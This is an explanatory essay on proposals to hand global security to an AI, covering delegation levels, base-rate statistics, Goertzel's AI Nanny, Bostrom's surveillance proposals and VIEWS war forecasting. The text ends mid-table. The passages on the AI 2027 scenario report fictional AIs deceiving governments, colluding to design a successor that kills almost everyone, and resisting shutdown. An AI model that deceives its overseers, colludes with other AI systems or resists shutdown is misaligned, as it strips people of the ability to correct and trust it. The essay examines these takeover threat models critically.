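# Entrusting global security to an AI: what prediction can do, and the risks of concentrated authority

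## The idea of handing security to an AI, and how to judge it

Proposals to entrust global security to an artificial intelligence (AI) would give an advanced AI system, here called a *security AI*, the job of preventing wars, terrorist attacks or cyber-attacks. They differ greatly in how much power they would give it. Some writers want a system that warns governments, and others want one that governs the world. A security AI's *mandate* is the tasks, powers, territory and duration that a proposal gives it. Judging a mandate takes some statistics, some knowledge of why wars begin and how AI systems behave, and some political philosophy, because whoever can disarm an army can also use that power for other purposes.

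### The argument for a guardian

The simplest argument for handing security to an AI starts with destructive technology getting cheaper and easier to use. As it does, more people become able to kill on a large scale, eventually including some who want to. Governments react too slowly to stop them and distrust one another too much to act together. The argument concludes that something faster and more impartial than a government should be responsible for security.

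In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would rediscover the method, and a ban on the ingredients would fail because nobody can take all the glass and metal out of circulation. Deterrence would fail too, since a few people would use the bomb whatever happened to them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He suggests that persuading half of them not to might remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk, because nobody knows whether the next such weapon would need one willing user to wreck a civilisation or many thousands. The remaining option is for a state to watch its citizens closely enough to stop an attack while somebody is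 still preparing it.

Surveillance of citizens does not prevent war between states. If a new weapon gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first, two states have reason to attack each other even if both have perfect order at home. Bostrom therefore concludes that a general defence would need both extremely effective policing inside states and strong governance between them. A single AI meant to prevent both terrorism and war would have to address both problems, which may need quite different remedies.

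Researchers disagree about how fast the danger is growing. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) reported in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that the price of gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, was halving about every 15 months. They cited an estimate that 30,000 people already had the skill and equipment to create new pathogens, and expected AI assistants to multiply that number. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance as the cure. Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He acknowledges that he says almost nothing about the remedies' drawbacks, explaining that he set out to describe the problem.

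A reader could accept every premise of the argument and still reject its last step, which is to entrust security to an AI. Somebody who fears home-made pathogens could instead favour restricting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, which is one of Bostrom's own suggestions. Supporters of that last step need to show separately that an AI would protect us better than people and institutions would, and that its speed and supposed impartiality are worth the authority it would need.

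### Five levels of delegation

Proposals differ in how much authority they would give an AI. They can be sorted into five levels, each handing over more than the one before. The examples in the table are imaginary.

| Level | War | Terrorist plot | Cyber-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Puts the chance of fighting on a disputed border within six months at 15% | Estimates the chance of an attack in a city this year | Estimates how likely criminals are to exploit a new software flaw |
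| Warn | Alerts diplomats once that chance passes an agreed mark | Flags one person's purchases to a police analyst | Tells a hospital that an intruder may be in its network |
| Recommend | Proposes sending mediators | Proposes searching the person's home | Proposes disconnecting the affected machines |
| Act | Disables a missile battery without waiting for an order | Freezes the person's bank account | Disconnects the machines |
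| Govern | Sets the size of every state's army and enforces the limit | Decides which chemicals and which research the public may have | Decides who may connect to the internet, and on what terms |

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank created for remotely operated undersea equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later distinguished four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade AI agents by the role left to the user, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only watch. All these scales measure how far a machine works without its user. A security AI also has power over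 people who are not its users and never agreed to its use, which is why the levels of delegation continue past "act" to "govern".

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can require even a very able agent to consult its user before every step. In the same way, a government could confine the most capable AI in existence to forecasting. Greater capability alone is no reason to move an AI up a level.

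The mandate also includes the AI's scope, not just its level of authority. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, an AI classifies what each wearer is doing, and a human officer reviews any suspicious footage and chooses the response. The AI only warns, but it monitors everything everyone does, and few people would call that arrangement modest just because a human decides how to respond.

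### Why evidence for one level does not carry over to the next

Advocates of a security AI can point to real successes of prediction, but these don't show that handing security to an AI would make people safer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a prediction from the decision somebody makes with it and the outcome that follows, and explains that an accurate system can leave outcomes no better than before. The paper covers courts, hospitals, schools and social services, where the stakes and the data are unlike those of war, but the same gap between prediction and outcome can arise just as easily in a border dispute.

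An AI's forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, fighting follows in 15% of the cases where it puts the chance at 15%. But if it warns the foreign ministry whenever the chance reaches 15%, the warnings given at that figure will include between five and six false alarms for every true one, and the ministry may stop reading them. Even with good forecasts, whether the warnings are worth having depends on where somebody sets the threshold and how much harm a needless alert does.

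Recommending an action requires knowing what would prevent fighting, whereas the system has learned what tends to come before it. Reinforcing the border might deter the other side or provoke it, and a 15% forecast is equally compatible with both. Finding out which is more likely requires comparing cases where governments sent reinforcements with similar cases where they did not, and such comparisons are scarce.

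Even if the AI's recommendations turn out well, officials share the credit, because they chose among them and presumably rejected the foolish ones. Removing the officials would let the system act at once, but nobody knows how well it would do without them. Opponents will also adapt. A general who knows exactly what triggers an automatic response can avoid the trigger or set it off on purpose. The system's record also becomes harder to interpret, because when a feared attack never comes, it may be that the AI prevented it or that nobody was going to attack.

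Governing is even harder to judge from a trial. People can judge a system that only acts by the rules they wrote for it, but a system that governs writes the rules, perhaps including the ones by which people would judge it. States would also respond to such a system by arming against it or trying to capture it, and no smaller trial reproduces that. If governments can end the trial whenever they like, they are testing a much weaker kind of authority than the one proposed.

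### Measuring an alarm

Four terms make it possible to say how good a warning system is, and a smoke alarm is enough to explain them. Imagine an alarm in a kitchen over 10,000 evenings of cooking, with these results:

| | Fire | No fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| Alarm stays silent | 1 | 9,790 | 9,791 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

- The *base rate* is how common the event is in the whole set: 10 fires in 10,000 evenings, or 0.1%.
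- *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the system flags: 9 fires out of 10, or 90%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake: 200 out of 9,990, or about 2%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real: 9 out of 209, or about 4%.

People often confuse sensitivity with precision, and the difference here is between 90% and 4%. The alarm catches nearly every fire, and yet when it sounds there is almost certainly no fire. Nothing is wrong with the device. Harmless evenings outnumber fires by 999 to 1, so a small rate of error among the harmless evenings swamps the few real cases. The formula makes the dependence plain:

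precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If the same alarm were installed in a workshop where fires are ten times as common, its precision would rise to about 31%, even though the alarm itself had not improved. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes the same pattern in medical tests: sensitivity is generally stable for a given test, whereas precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, changes with how common the disease is. A vendor who quotes only a security system's sensitivity therefore leaves out its precision, the figure that matters most to the person it flags.

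Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The alarm is correct on about 98% of evenings, while an alarm with no battery, which never sounds, is correct on 99.9%. The owner also cannot simply turn up the sensitivity to catch the tenth fire, because doing so usually sets the alarm off for more burnt toast.

Societies tolerate many false alarms when each one does little harm. Fire crews in England attended 169,153 false alarms from faulty or accidentally triggered equipment in 2025, and 40,350 fires in buildings, according to the housing ministry's *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending December 2025* (MHCLG, 2026). (These figures do not give the alarms' precision, because neighbours and passers-by report fires too.) A needless trip by a fire engine wastes part of an hour. If the response to an alarm is a raid on somebody's home or a strike on a missile base, 200 mistakes for every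 nine successes is much harder to accept. The error rates in the same table can therefore be acceptable for a system that issues warnings but not for one that acts on them.

### Three terms from the far end of the scale

Writers who favour the highest level of delegation usually have in mind a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) introduces the term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. *Corrigibility* is an AI's readiness to let people correct it, change its goals or shut it down.

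A singleton could be a machine or a democratic world republic. It could improve security by ending arms races, which rival states find very hard to do. But if a singleton is bad, no other state can overtake it, shelter its refugees or show its people a better way to live. An AI that could stop anyone from switching it off might still be corrigible and let them do so, but everyone's protection would then depend on its remaining willing.

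### Questions for judging a proposal

Anyone who wants to hand security to an AI ought to bear the burden of proof. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that systems that make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, such as hiring tools, are illegitimate by default unless their developers can show how they avoid a set of recurring flaws. A security AI could do far more harm than a hiring tool, so its advocates should arguably meet a standard at least as strict. They have six questions to answer, and a good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another.

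1. What does the proposal delegate? The answer should name the level for each task, along with the territory and the duration. "Using AI to keep the peace" could mean a weekly forecast or a world government.
2. Can the system predict the threat? This calls for its sensitivity, its false-positive rate and, above all, its precision at the base rate found in the real world.
3. Does acting on the prediction help? The test is whether fewer people come to harm than would have done without the system, and the count has to include those whom it flags wrongly.
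4. Will the system keep to its task? It would have to do so under pressure, in situations unlike any it met in training, and while clever opponents are trying to mislead it.
5. Who controls it? Somebody builds the system, houses it and can alter its goals. A proposal should say who, and what would stop them from turning it on their rivals.
6. Can people withdraw its authority? A right to switch the system off is worth little if the AI can resist, if no lawful body has the power to give the order, or if by then nobody remembers how to manage without it.

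## What the proposals ask for

Existing proposals describe at length what a security AI would be able to do, but are much vaguer about who would own it, how long it would serve and how anybody could stop it. Most assume that more and more people will be able to cause a catastrophe, and the case for such an AI depends heavily on whether that is true.

### Goertzel's temporary nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel drew up the most detailed design in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), and developed the idea a year later in a journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. Futurists use "the Singularity" to mean a burst of technological change, driven by self-improving AI, whose outcome nobody can foresee. Goertzel's "AI Nanny" would restrain technology while people worked out how to go through that change safely.

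He describes its intelligence as only somewhat above the human level, though he adds that it might exceed ours by as much as ours exceeds an ape's. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide, control a huge force of robots, and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and building automation systems. One of its goals would be to block any technology that threatened its work. It would also aim to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, which extends its mandate far beyond security and into governing.

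The restraints on the Nanny are goals too. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, against rapidly raising its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. Nobody would vote, so the Nanny would have to estimate what people would oppose. It would also listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its goals. It would have to give up control of the world within 200 years, to a more intelligent AI and not to people. Goertzel admits the 200-year figure is somewhat arbitrary. His list includes no way for people to dismiss the Nanny sooner.

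Goertzel concedes that installing the Nanny would take something like a world government. Either one party would install the Nanny without asking anyone's permission, or the most powerful states would have to cooperate far more closely than they do now. He finds both conceivable.

Goertzel's argument has five premises: (1) nobody can halt the advance of technology; (2) destruction keeps getting cheaper; (3) people are less and less able to monitor what others are developing; (4) a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to bring about a good Singularity; and (5) a permanent halt to new technology would be undesirable. Without the fourth premise, there would be little reason to build a Nanny first. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, cited in the reference entry *Nanny AI*, reject it because they think a safe nanny would require solving most of the same problems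 as the more ambitious AI. The fifth fits awkwardly with the later article, where Goertzel allows for a Nanny that forestalls the Singularity for ever.

Goertzel advocates the Nanny reluctantly. He writes that he hates bosses and bureaucracies, and he defends the Nanny much as one might defend government, as something unpleasant that human nature makes necessary. He admits that it might misinterpret its goals, including the goal of listening to people who tell it that it has misinterpreted them, and claims only that the alternatives are worse.

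### Bostrom's surveillance and world governance

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is about what the world's institutions would need to be capable of, and AI is only one component. The paper describes the present world as being in a "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing serious crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems of cooperation between states when vital security interests are at stake.
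- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world has left this condition. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

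Bostrom argues that the solution is much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance between them. His High-tech Panopticon would provide the policing. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world output. The Panopticon's AI would only issue warnings, while the global authority would govern. The hypothesis doesn't require that authority to be democratic, and a single superpower able to impose order in an emergency would be enough.

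Bostrom says he has found only a *pro tanto* reason for these measures, meaning one that counts in their favour but that other reasons may outweigh. He gives no overall verdict. Despots could use the surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everyone else. A pernicious ideology that took over a world government might stay in power permanently. Bostrom also suspects that stronger policing at home could make wars between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have relied on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

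Bostrom also sees a danger in waiting. The system would take many years to build, whereas a newly discovered weapon might leave only hours or days to respond. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism" because somebody might later switch it on. To reduce that risk, designers could require several independent bodies to approve before the system would operate. This is closer to an off switch than anything in Goertzel's list. Bostrom also thinks it might be prudent to begin with narrower measures, such as tracking laboratory equipment and checking staff backgrounds.

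### A friendly ruler or a secret police

Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, argues that states cannot regain control just by watching their citizens more closely, because the technologies that let small groups attack on a large scale also weaken states' ability to enforce their laws. Torres concludes that the only plausible solution is a "supersingleton", a world order run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a new social contract. If so, that would be a reason to prioritize the control problem, which is how to make sure that an AI more capable than humans improves human lives. However, someone would have to build this ruler and get the world to accept it, and the most likely candidates are states, whose ability to enforce laws is weakening by Torres's own account.

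Alexey Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, tries to do without a superintelligence altogether. He assumes that nobody knows how to make one safe, and that a superintelligent nanny would therefore bring back the problem it was meant to solve. His alternative uses *narrow AI*, systems that excel at particular tasks such as code-breaking or analysing surveillance data but have no general intelligence. The plan has four steps:

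1. A country gains a decisive advantage over all others through narrow AI, and knows that it has done so.
2. It uses the advantage to take over the world.
3. It sets up a global "AI Police" to watch for dangerous AI research, biological threats and nuclear weapons.
4. It bans advanced AI research, or lets it proceed slowly along some safe path.

Turchin expects the advantage to arise inside the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most likely the US National Security Agency or the Chinese government, and to last perhaps no more than a year. He compares it to the advantage the Allies gained by breaking the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The codebreakers could be fairly confident that they were ahead, because the Germans would have switched to harder codes if they had had similar machines.

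He says the plan "is not what we recommend" and calls it dangerous and immoral. A country that overestimated its lead could start a world war, and one that succeeded could become a global tyranny or come under the control of corrupt officials. He much prefers a United Nations committee for the prevention of global risks, though he thinks it unlikely and believes it would need AI Police too. But he ends by suggesting that narrow AI may be the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence. The paper is best read as a forecast of what a ruthless government might do, written by someone who fears the other outcomes are worse.

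### The treaty AI in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), has two endings. An AI keeps the peace in the one where the race to build superintelligence continues. By 2028 an American superintelligence called Agent-5 has convinced the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and China's AI systems have made the same case to Beijing about America. Both countries arm rapidly. In 2029 they agree to stop and, as the superintelligences themselves propose, to replace both AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, instructed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two AIs design it together, and international monitors watch as America installs it on its chips.

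The deal is a sham because neither AI ever shared its makers' goals, and the compromise they built into Consensus-1 was between their own goals. Consensus-1 waits while it gathers power and wins people's trust, then kills almost everybody with biological weapons in mid-2030. The story is fiction and proves nothing about what a real treaty AI would do, but it illustrates a weakness in the tempting safeguard of letting each side's AI check the other's. The check works only if the two AIs have no common interest in deceiving the people they serve.

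AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variation on the group's earlier scenario. In it, the leading company has two close rivals, and its misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. A reader who commented on the forum version, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, describes this story's Consensus-1 as an enforcer. It limits Agent-4 to a quarter of the resources of space and a Chinese AI to half, and a robotic police force deals with anyone who breaks the treaty.

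In the most extreme proposal, a short post on an internet forum, the writer wants an AI with "unlimited authority" to govern the world and neutralise threats before they emerge. The writer claims without evidence that the technology already exists, and does not say who would build the AI or what would happen if it went wrong. The post is a weak argument, but it shows what people can end up proposing when they accept that destruction is easy and don't question the remedy.

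| Proposal | Task | Highest level and main powers | Owner | Duration | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | Delay the Singularity; help end disease and scarcity | Govern: worldwide surveillance, robots, a veto over new technology | One party acting alone, or the great powers together | Up to 200 years | Must hand over to a more intelligent AI |
| Bostrom | Prevent devastation by individuals or states | Warn: AI flags suspicious behaviour and officers respond, under a global authority | States, with a world institution or a dominant superpower | Open-ended | None fixed; several bodies might have to permit its operation |
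| Torres | Protect people from newly powerful small groups | Govern: supreme authority over the world | A friendly superintelligence, under a social contract | None given in the abstract | None given in the abstract |
| Turchin | Prevent superintelligence and other global catastrophes | Act: finds and stops dangerous people and projects | The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower | No end date | None |
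| *AI 2027* | End the arms race between America and China | Govern: replaces both countries' AIs, then runs industry and armed drones | Both governments, in name | No end date | None described |
| Forum post | Neutralise all major threats | Govern: "unlimited authority" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Plans that leave enforcement to governments

Some of the most detailed plans of 2025 and 2026 start from a similar fear of advanced technology but leave enforcement to states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, and check compliance by tracking the specialised chips that training depends on. They would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence.

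Kokotajlo's team now argues for something similar. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that in the team's *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two countries strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040 and keeps the whole process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the aim is to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. The two countries would then move the chips to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other side could check that monitoring equipment was in place and that nobody had tampered with it.

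In Plan A, the people who also imagined Consensus-1 recommend inspection. Monitoring equipment would let each government check whether the other was cheating, and the governments would decide how to respond. This is at most a warning system on the scale of delegation.

Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, explains why even this may be difficult. He thinks people should not build such machines until someone has shown that they are reliably stable and obedient. He doubts that people will wait, because the machines could give their builders immense power and arms races are hard to resist. A security AI with the powers Goertzel describes would be such a machine, so Bess's condition applies to it as well as to the threats it is meant to guard against.

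### The arithmetic of many actors

Bostrom notes that when many actors each have some independent chance of doing a thing, the probability that somebody does it approaches certainty as their number grows. The calculation is short. If one actor has a yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that this actor does not is 1 − *p*. For *N* independent actors, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, which gives:

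yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose 1,000 people or groups could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. These figures are invented, and none of the proposals contains measured ones. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%. Over ten years it reaches 63%, even though any particular actor is almost certain not to cause one.

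| Case | Actors | Yearly chance for each | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| Ten times as many actors | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Defence stops nine catastrophes in ten | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Both changes together | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| Chances depend on a shared cause | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 on average | 1.0% | 9.6% |

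The fourth row gives the same risks as the first because, when *p* is small, the risk depends almost entirely on *N* multiplied by *p*. A tenfold improvement in defence therefore cancels a tenfold increase in the number of dangerous people. Catastrophe also does not become certain in the long run if defence keeps improving. If each actor's chance in the starting case fell by a fifth every year, the total risk over an unlimited future would be about 39%.

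If attacks are correlated, the chance of any attack in a given year can fall while the chance of many rises. Suppose that nobody can attack until a workable recipe leaks, that this happens in one year out of 100, and that each of the 1,000 actors then has a 1 in 100 chance of using it before the authorities shut it down. Each actor's average chance is still 1 in 10,000 a year, but the yearly risk of any attack falls from 9.5% to about 1%. A year with a leak, though, brings about ten attacks. If the world can survive one attack but not ten, correlation makes things worse, because the yearly chance of ten or more rises from practically nothing to about 1 in 200. Bostrom gives a reason to expect some clustering: after one city has been destroyed, the idea of destroying a city occurs to people everywhere.

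In the starting case, halving the number of actors nearly halves the risk, from 9.5% to 4.9%, whereas Bostrom estimated a cut of only 5 or 10%. The two estimates differ because Bostrom allows for uncertainty about how many attacks it would take to bring down a civilisation. A new weapon might require one willing person, ten, a hundred, a thousand or ten thousand, and he treats each of these scales as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of willing people helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two covers about 30% of one tenfold step, so if the possibilities span four such steps, the chance that the number required falls in that range is about 7.5%.

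The same arithmetic applies to a security AI. Even if it removed every danger in the starting case, people would be safer with it only if its own yearly chance of causing a catastrophe were below 9.5%. Putting one AI in charge reduces the number of actors from a thousand to one, but that one has far more power than any of those it replaced.

### Does offence outrun defence?

Everything in the table depends on whether attackers are gaining faster than defenders. Goertzel thinks the trend towards cheaper destruction is clear and sees no reason why it should stop. Hanson is sceptical. Hendrycks and colleagues point to falling prices for gene synthesis, which show that one ingredient of an attack is becoming cheaper, but not how quickly people could detect an outbreak or produce a vaccine. Somebody would have to measure progress in both attack and defence to establish that attackers are gaining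 faster.

More than seventy years after Hiroshima, Bostrom counts only nine states with nuclear weapons and no terrorist group believed ever to have had one, because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are so hard to produce. This suggests that a scarce material can keep the number of dangerous actors small for a long time. Biological threats are harder to limit this way, since security specialists increasingly worry about information and technique, which spread more easily than uranium. Many people can carry out cyber-attacks, including criminals who have extorted money from city governments, but the damage so far has been far less than that of a nuclear bomb.

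Technology can strengthen or weaken a state's incentive to strike first. Before the mid-1960s, Bostrom writes, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Strategists then came to believe that missile submarines made it practically impossible to destroy an enemy's whole arsenal in one attack, and the temptation to strike first receded. Although the submarines were terrible weapons, they made the world more stable. Bostrom warns that better sensors, drones and AI could undo some of this stability by making hidden missiles easier to find.

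*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether AI with general, human-like abilities would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more people destructive capabilities. The choice of remedy depends on the answer. Watching individuals might help if more people acquire dangerous capabilities, since *N* rises. It would not address a shift in the nuclear balance, because *N* stays at a handful of governments while *p* rises for each of them.

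Bostrom also recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as outbreak monitoring and better air filters. A good air filter lowers *p* for every would-be poisoner in a building without anyone having to identify them. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough where protection is much harder to invent than the weapon. The case for a guardian is strongest for such a weapon, though nobody has shown that such a weapon exists.

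## How well wars can be forecast

An AI can prevent a war only if someone foresees it. Researchers already publish monthly forecasts of armed conflict. Tests over time show that these forecasts are good at identifying where existing fighting will continue but much worse at identifying where fighting will start, which matters more for prevention.

### From past deaths to a monthly forecast

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) is a public forecasting system that Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run together. According to Uppsala University's *VIEWS*, it produces new forecasts every month that reach up to three years ahead. A system of this kind works in five steps:

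1. Divide the world into units. VIEWS uses whole countries and also a grid of small squares, each about 55 km across near the equator. It makes a separate forecast for each country or square in each month.
2. Collect data on every unit. The most important are the numbers of people killed there in earlier months, which the Uppsala Conflict Data Program compiles largely from news reports. Other data cover such things as population, terrain, climate, natural resources and the economy.
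3. Train statistical models on the past. A model learns how the state of a place in one month relates to the number of deaths there some months later.
4. Feed in the latest data. The models then estimate how likely violence is in each place, or how many people it will kill, for each month ahead.
5. Wait, and compare the forecasts with what happened and with the forecasts of a very simple rule. The usual rule is "no change", which expects next month to be like the last one.

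Predicting no change is surprisingly hard to beat, because wars tend to go on and peace tends to last. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues explain in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) that an earlier VIEWS competition asked for the change in the number of deaths, and most of the models did worse on common measures of error than a rule that always answered zero.

PRIO published a VIEWS forecast that Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria would have the most battle deaths in 2026, with about 28,300 in Ukraine. All of these places already had armed conflicts, so a newspaper reader could have guessed much of the list. A computer model has more to add when the question is how many people will die in which district, but there it can spread the risk too widely. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares VIEWS with a rival model, ShapeFinder, along the border between Kenya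 and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 grid squares and ShapeFinder in 8, while the true number of such squares was 7. (The paper presents ShapeFinder, so it may have picked a flattering example.)

PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) says that the British, German and Canadian governments use these forecasts, but that PRIO rarely learns how. PRIO is also working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on a protocol that would feed the forecasts into aid decisions automatically. This would move VIEWS a step from forecasting towards acting, though only to release money for food.

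### The VIEWS Prediction Challenge

The best test of these methods so far is a competition that the VIEWS team ran with money from the German foreign ministry. Thirteen teams entered 24 models. They had data up to April 2024 and had to submit forecasts by late June for every month from July 2024 to June 2025, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the outcomes. The teams also "forecast" the years 2018 to 2023 from earlier data, which is a weaker test because the modelers knew how those years had turned out.

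Hegre and colleagues asked forecasters to predict deaths in conflicts involving at least one state, either for countries worldwide or for grid squares in Africa and the Middle East. Forecasters had to give a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, because a single number can hide the danger. A government would want to know whether an average of 1.2 deaths means that one or two people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 99% chance nobody will die and a 1% chance that 120 people will.

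The main scoring rule was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here *F(x)* is the forecast probability of *x* deaths or fewer, *y* is the actual number, and the term in square brackets equals 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores zero, and higher scores are worse. If a model gives only one number, the CRPS is the size of its error. There were also two secondary scores. One measured how much probability a model gave to roughly the right number, and the other rewarded its 90% range for being narrow and for containing the actual number.

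The CRPS gives little credit for warning of a rare disaster. Suppose a town has a 1% chance of 120 deaths next month and a 99% chance of none. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities will score 0.012 if nobody dies and about 117.6 if the disaster happens, for an average of 1.188. A model that always predicts zero will average 1.2, so the perfect warning improves the average score by only 1%.

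The organisers supplied simple benchmarks. The most successful, Conflictology, takes a country's death tolls from the last 12 months and treats each as equally likely to recur. For a grid square, it also uses the tolls of the neighbouring squares. In February 2025, with several months to go, PRIO reported that Conflictology was ahead of every entrant at both the country and the grid level. An entry by Randahl and Vegelius was close behind it among the country forecasts. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) presents their method, which estimates how likely a country is to move from one state of conflict to another.

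After the window closed, a team from the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich came first among the entrants at the grid level, as Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) report in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*. Being first among the entrants does not settle whether they also overtook Conflictology. Their model first estimates whether anybody will die in a square and then, if so, how many. On the earlier years they could compare it directly with the benchmarks. These are the average scores, where lower is better:

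| Year | Munich team's main model | Always zero | Repeat the last value | Conflictology with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.386 | 0.147 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.144 | 0.107 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.123 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.928 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.457 | 1.131 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 9.750 | 0.250 |

The model beats these benchmarks every year, but its margin over "always zero" shrinks from about 12% in 2019 to 1% in 2022. A simulation by Mittermaier and colleagues suggests that such small gaps reflect real differences in quality, and the example of the town shows how they can. Still, years of work on machine learning have produced only a modest lead over a rule that never predicts any deaths.

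Predicting that the last recorded value will repeat works well until conditions change, and it failed badly in 2023. The forecasts for that year used data up to October 2022, which was probably one of the deadliest months of the Tigray war in Ethiopia. The rule would have projected that month's death toll through all of 2023, although a peace agreement halted the war just after the data ended.

### Good rankings, many false alarms

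Two models from 2025 use only the record of past deaths. Simon Polichinel von der Maase of PRIO built both and describes them in working papers. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) presents HydraNet, a neural network that treats monthly maps of deaths like frames of a film and learns to predict the next frames. It combines layers that detect patterns in space with a memory of earlier months. It forecasts the probability and scale of three types of violence: conflicts involving a state, fighting between other armed groups, and attacks on civilians. Von der Maase reports that it set a new record on all these tasks, but Mittermaier and colleagues write that deep learning has not yet fulfilled its promise in this field. HydraNet's results come from a test on 2016 to 2018, years that were long over when the paper appeared.

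The other model uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that fits smooth curves to data and estimates how uncertain they become as they extend into the future. In *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), von der Maase fitted them only to past violence in Africa, up to 2014, and forecast the 36 months from 2015 to 2017. The best version of VIEWS at the time had hundreds more inputs, including data on politics, geography and the economy, but it did only marginally better over the whole period and did worse in the first three months.

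The Gaussian-process model had an AUC of 0.93 and an average precision of 0.27. AUC, the "area under the curve", is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen violent case than to a randomly chosen peaceful one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. To find the *average precision*, you go down the list from highest risk to lowest, note the precision at each violent case, and average those figures. A random ranking would score roughly the base rate. Mittermaier and colleagues put that rate below 0.4% for grid squares in Africa and the Middle East between 1990 and 2017, so 0.27 is far better than chance.

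It still leaves room for a great many false alarms. Imagine 10,000 grid squares, of which 50 will see deadly violence next month. A model ranks them all by risk, with this result:

| Place in the ranking | Violent squares in this band | Violent squares found so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 14 | 14 of 50 | 56% |
| 26–100 | 13 | 27 of 50 | 27% |
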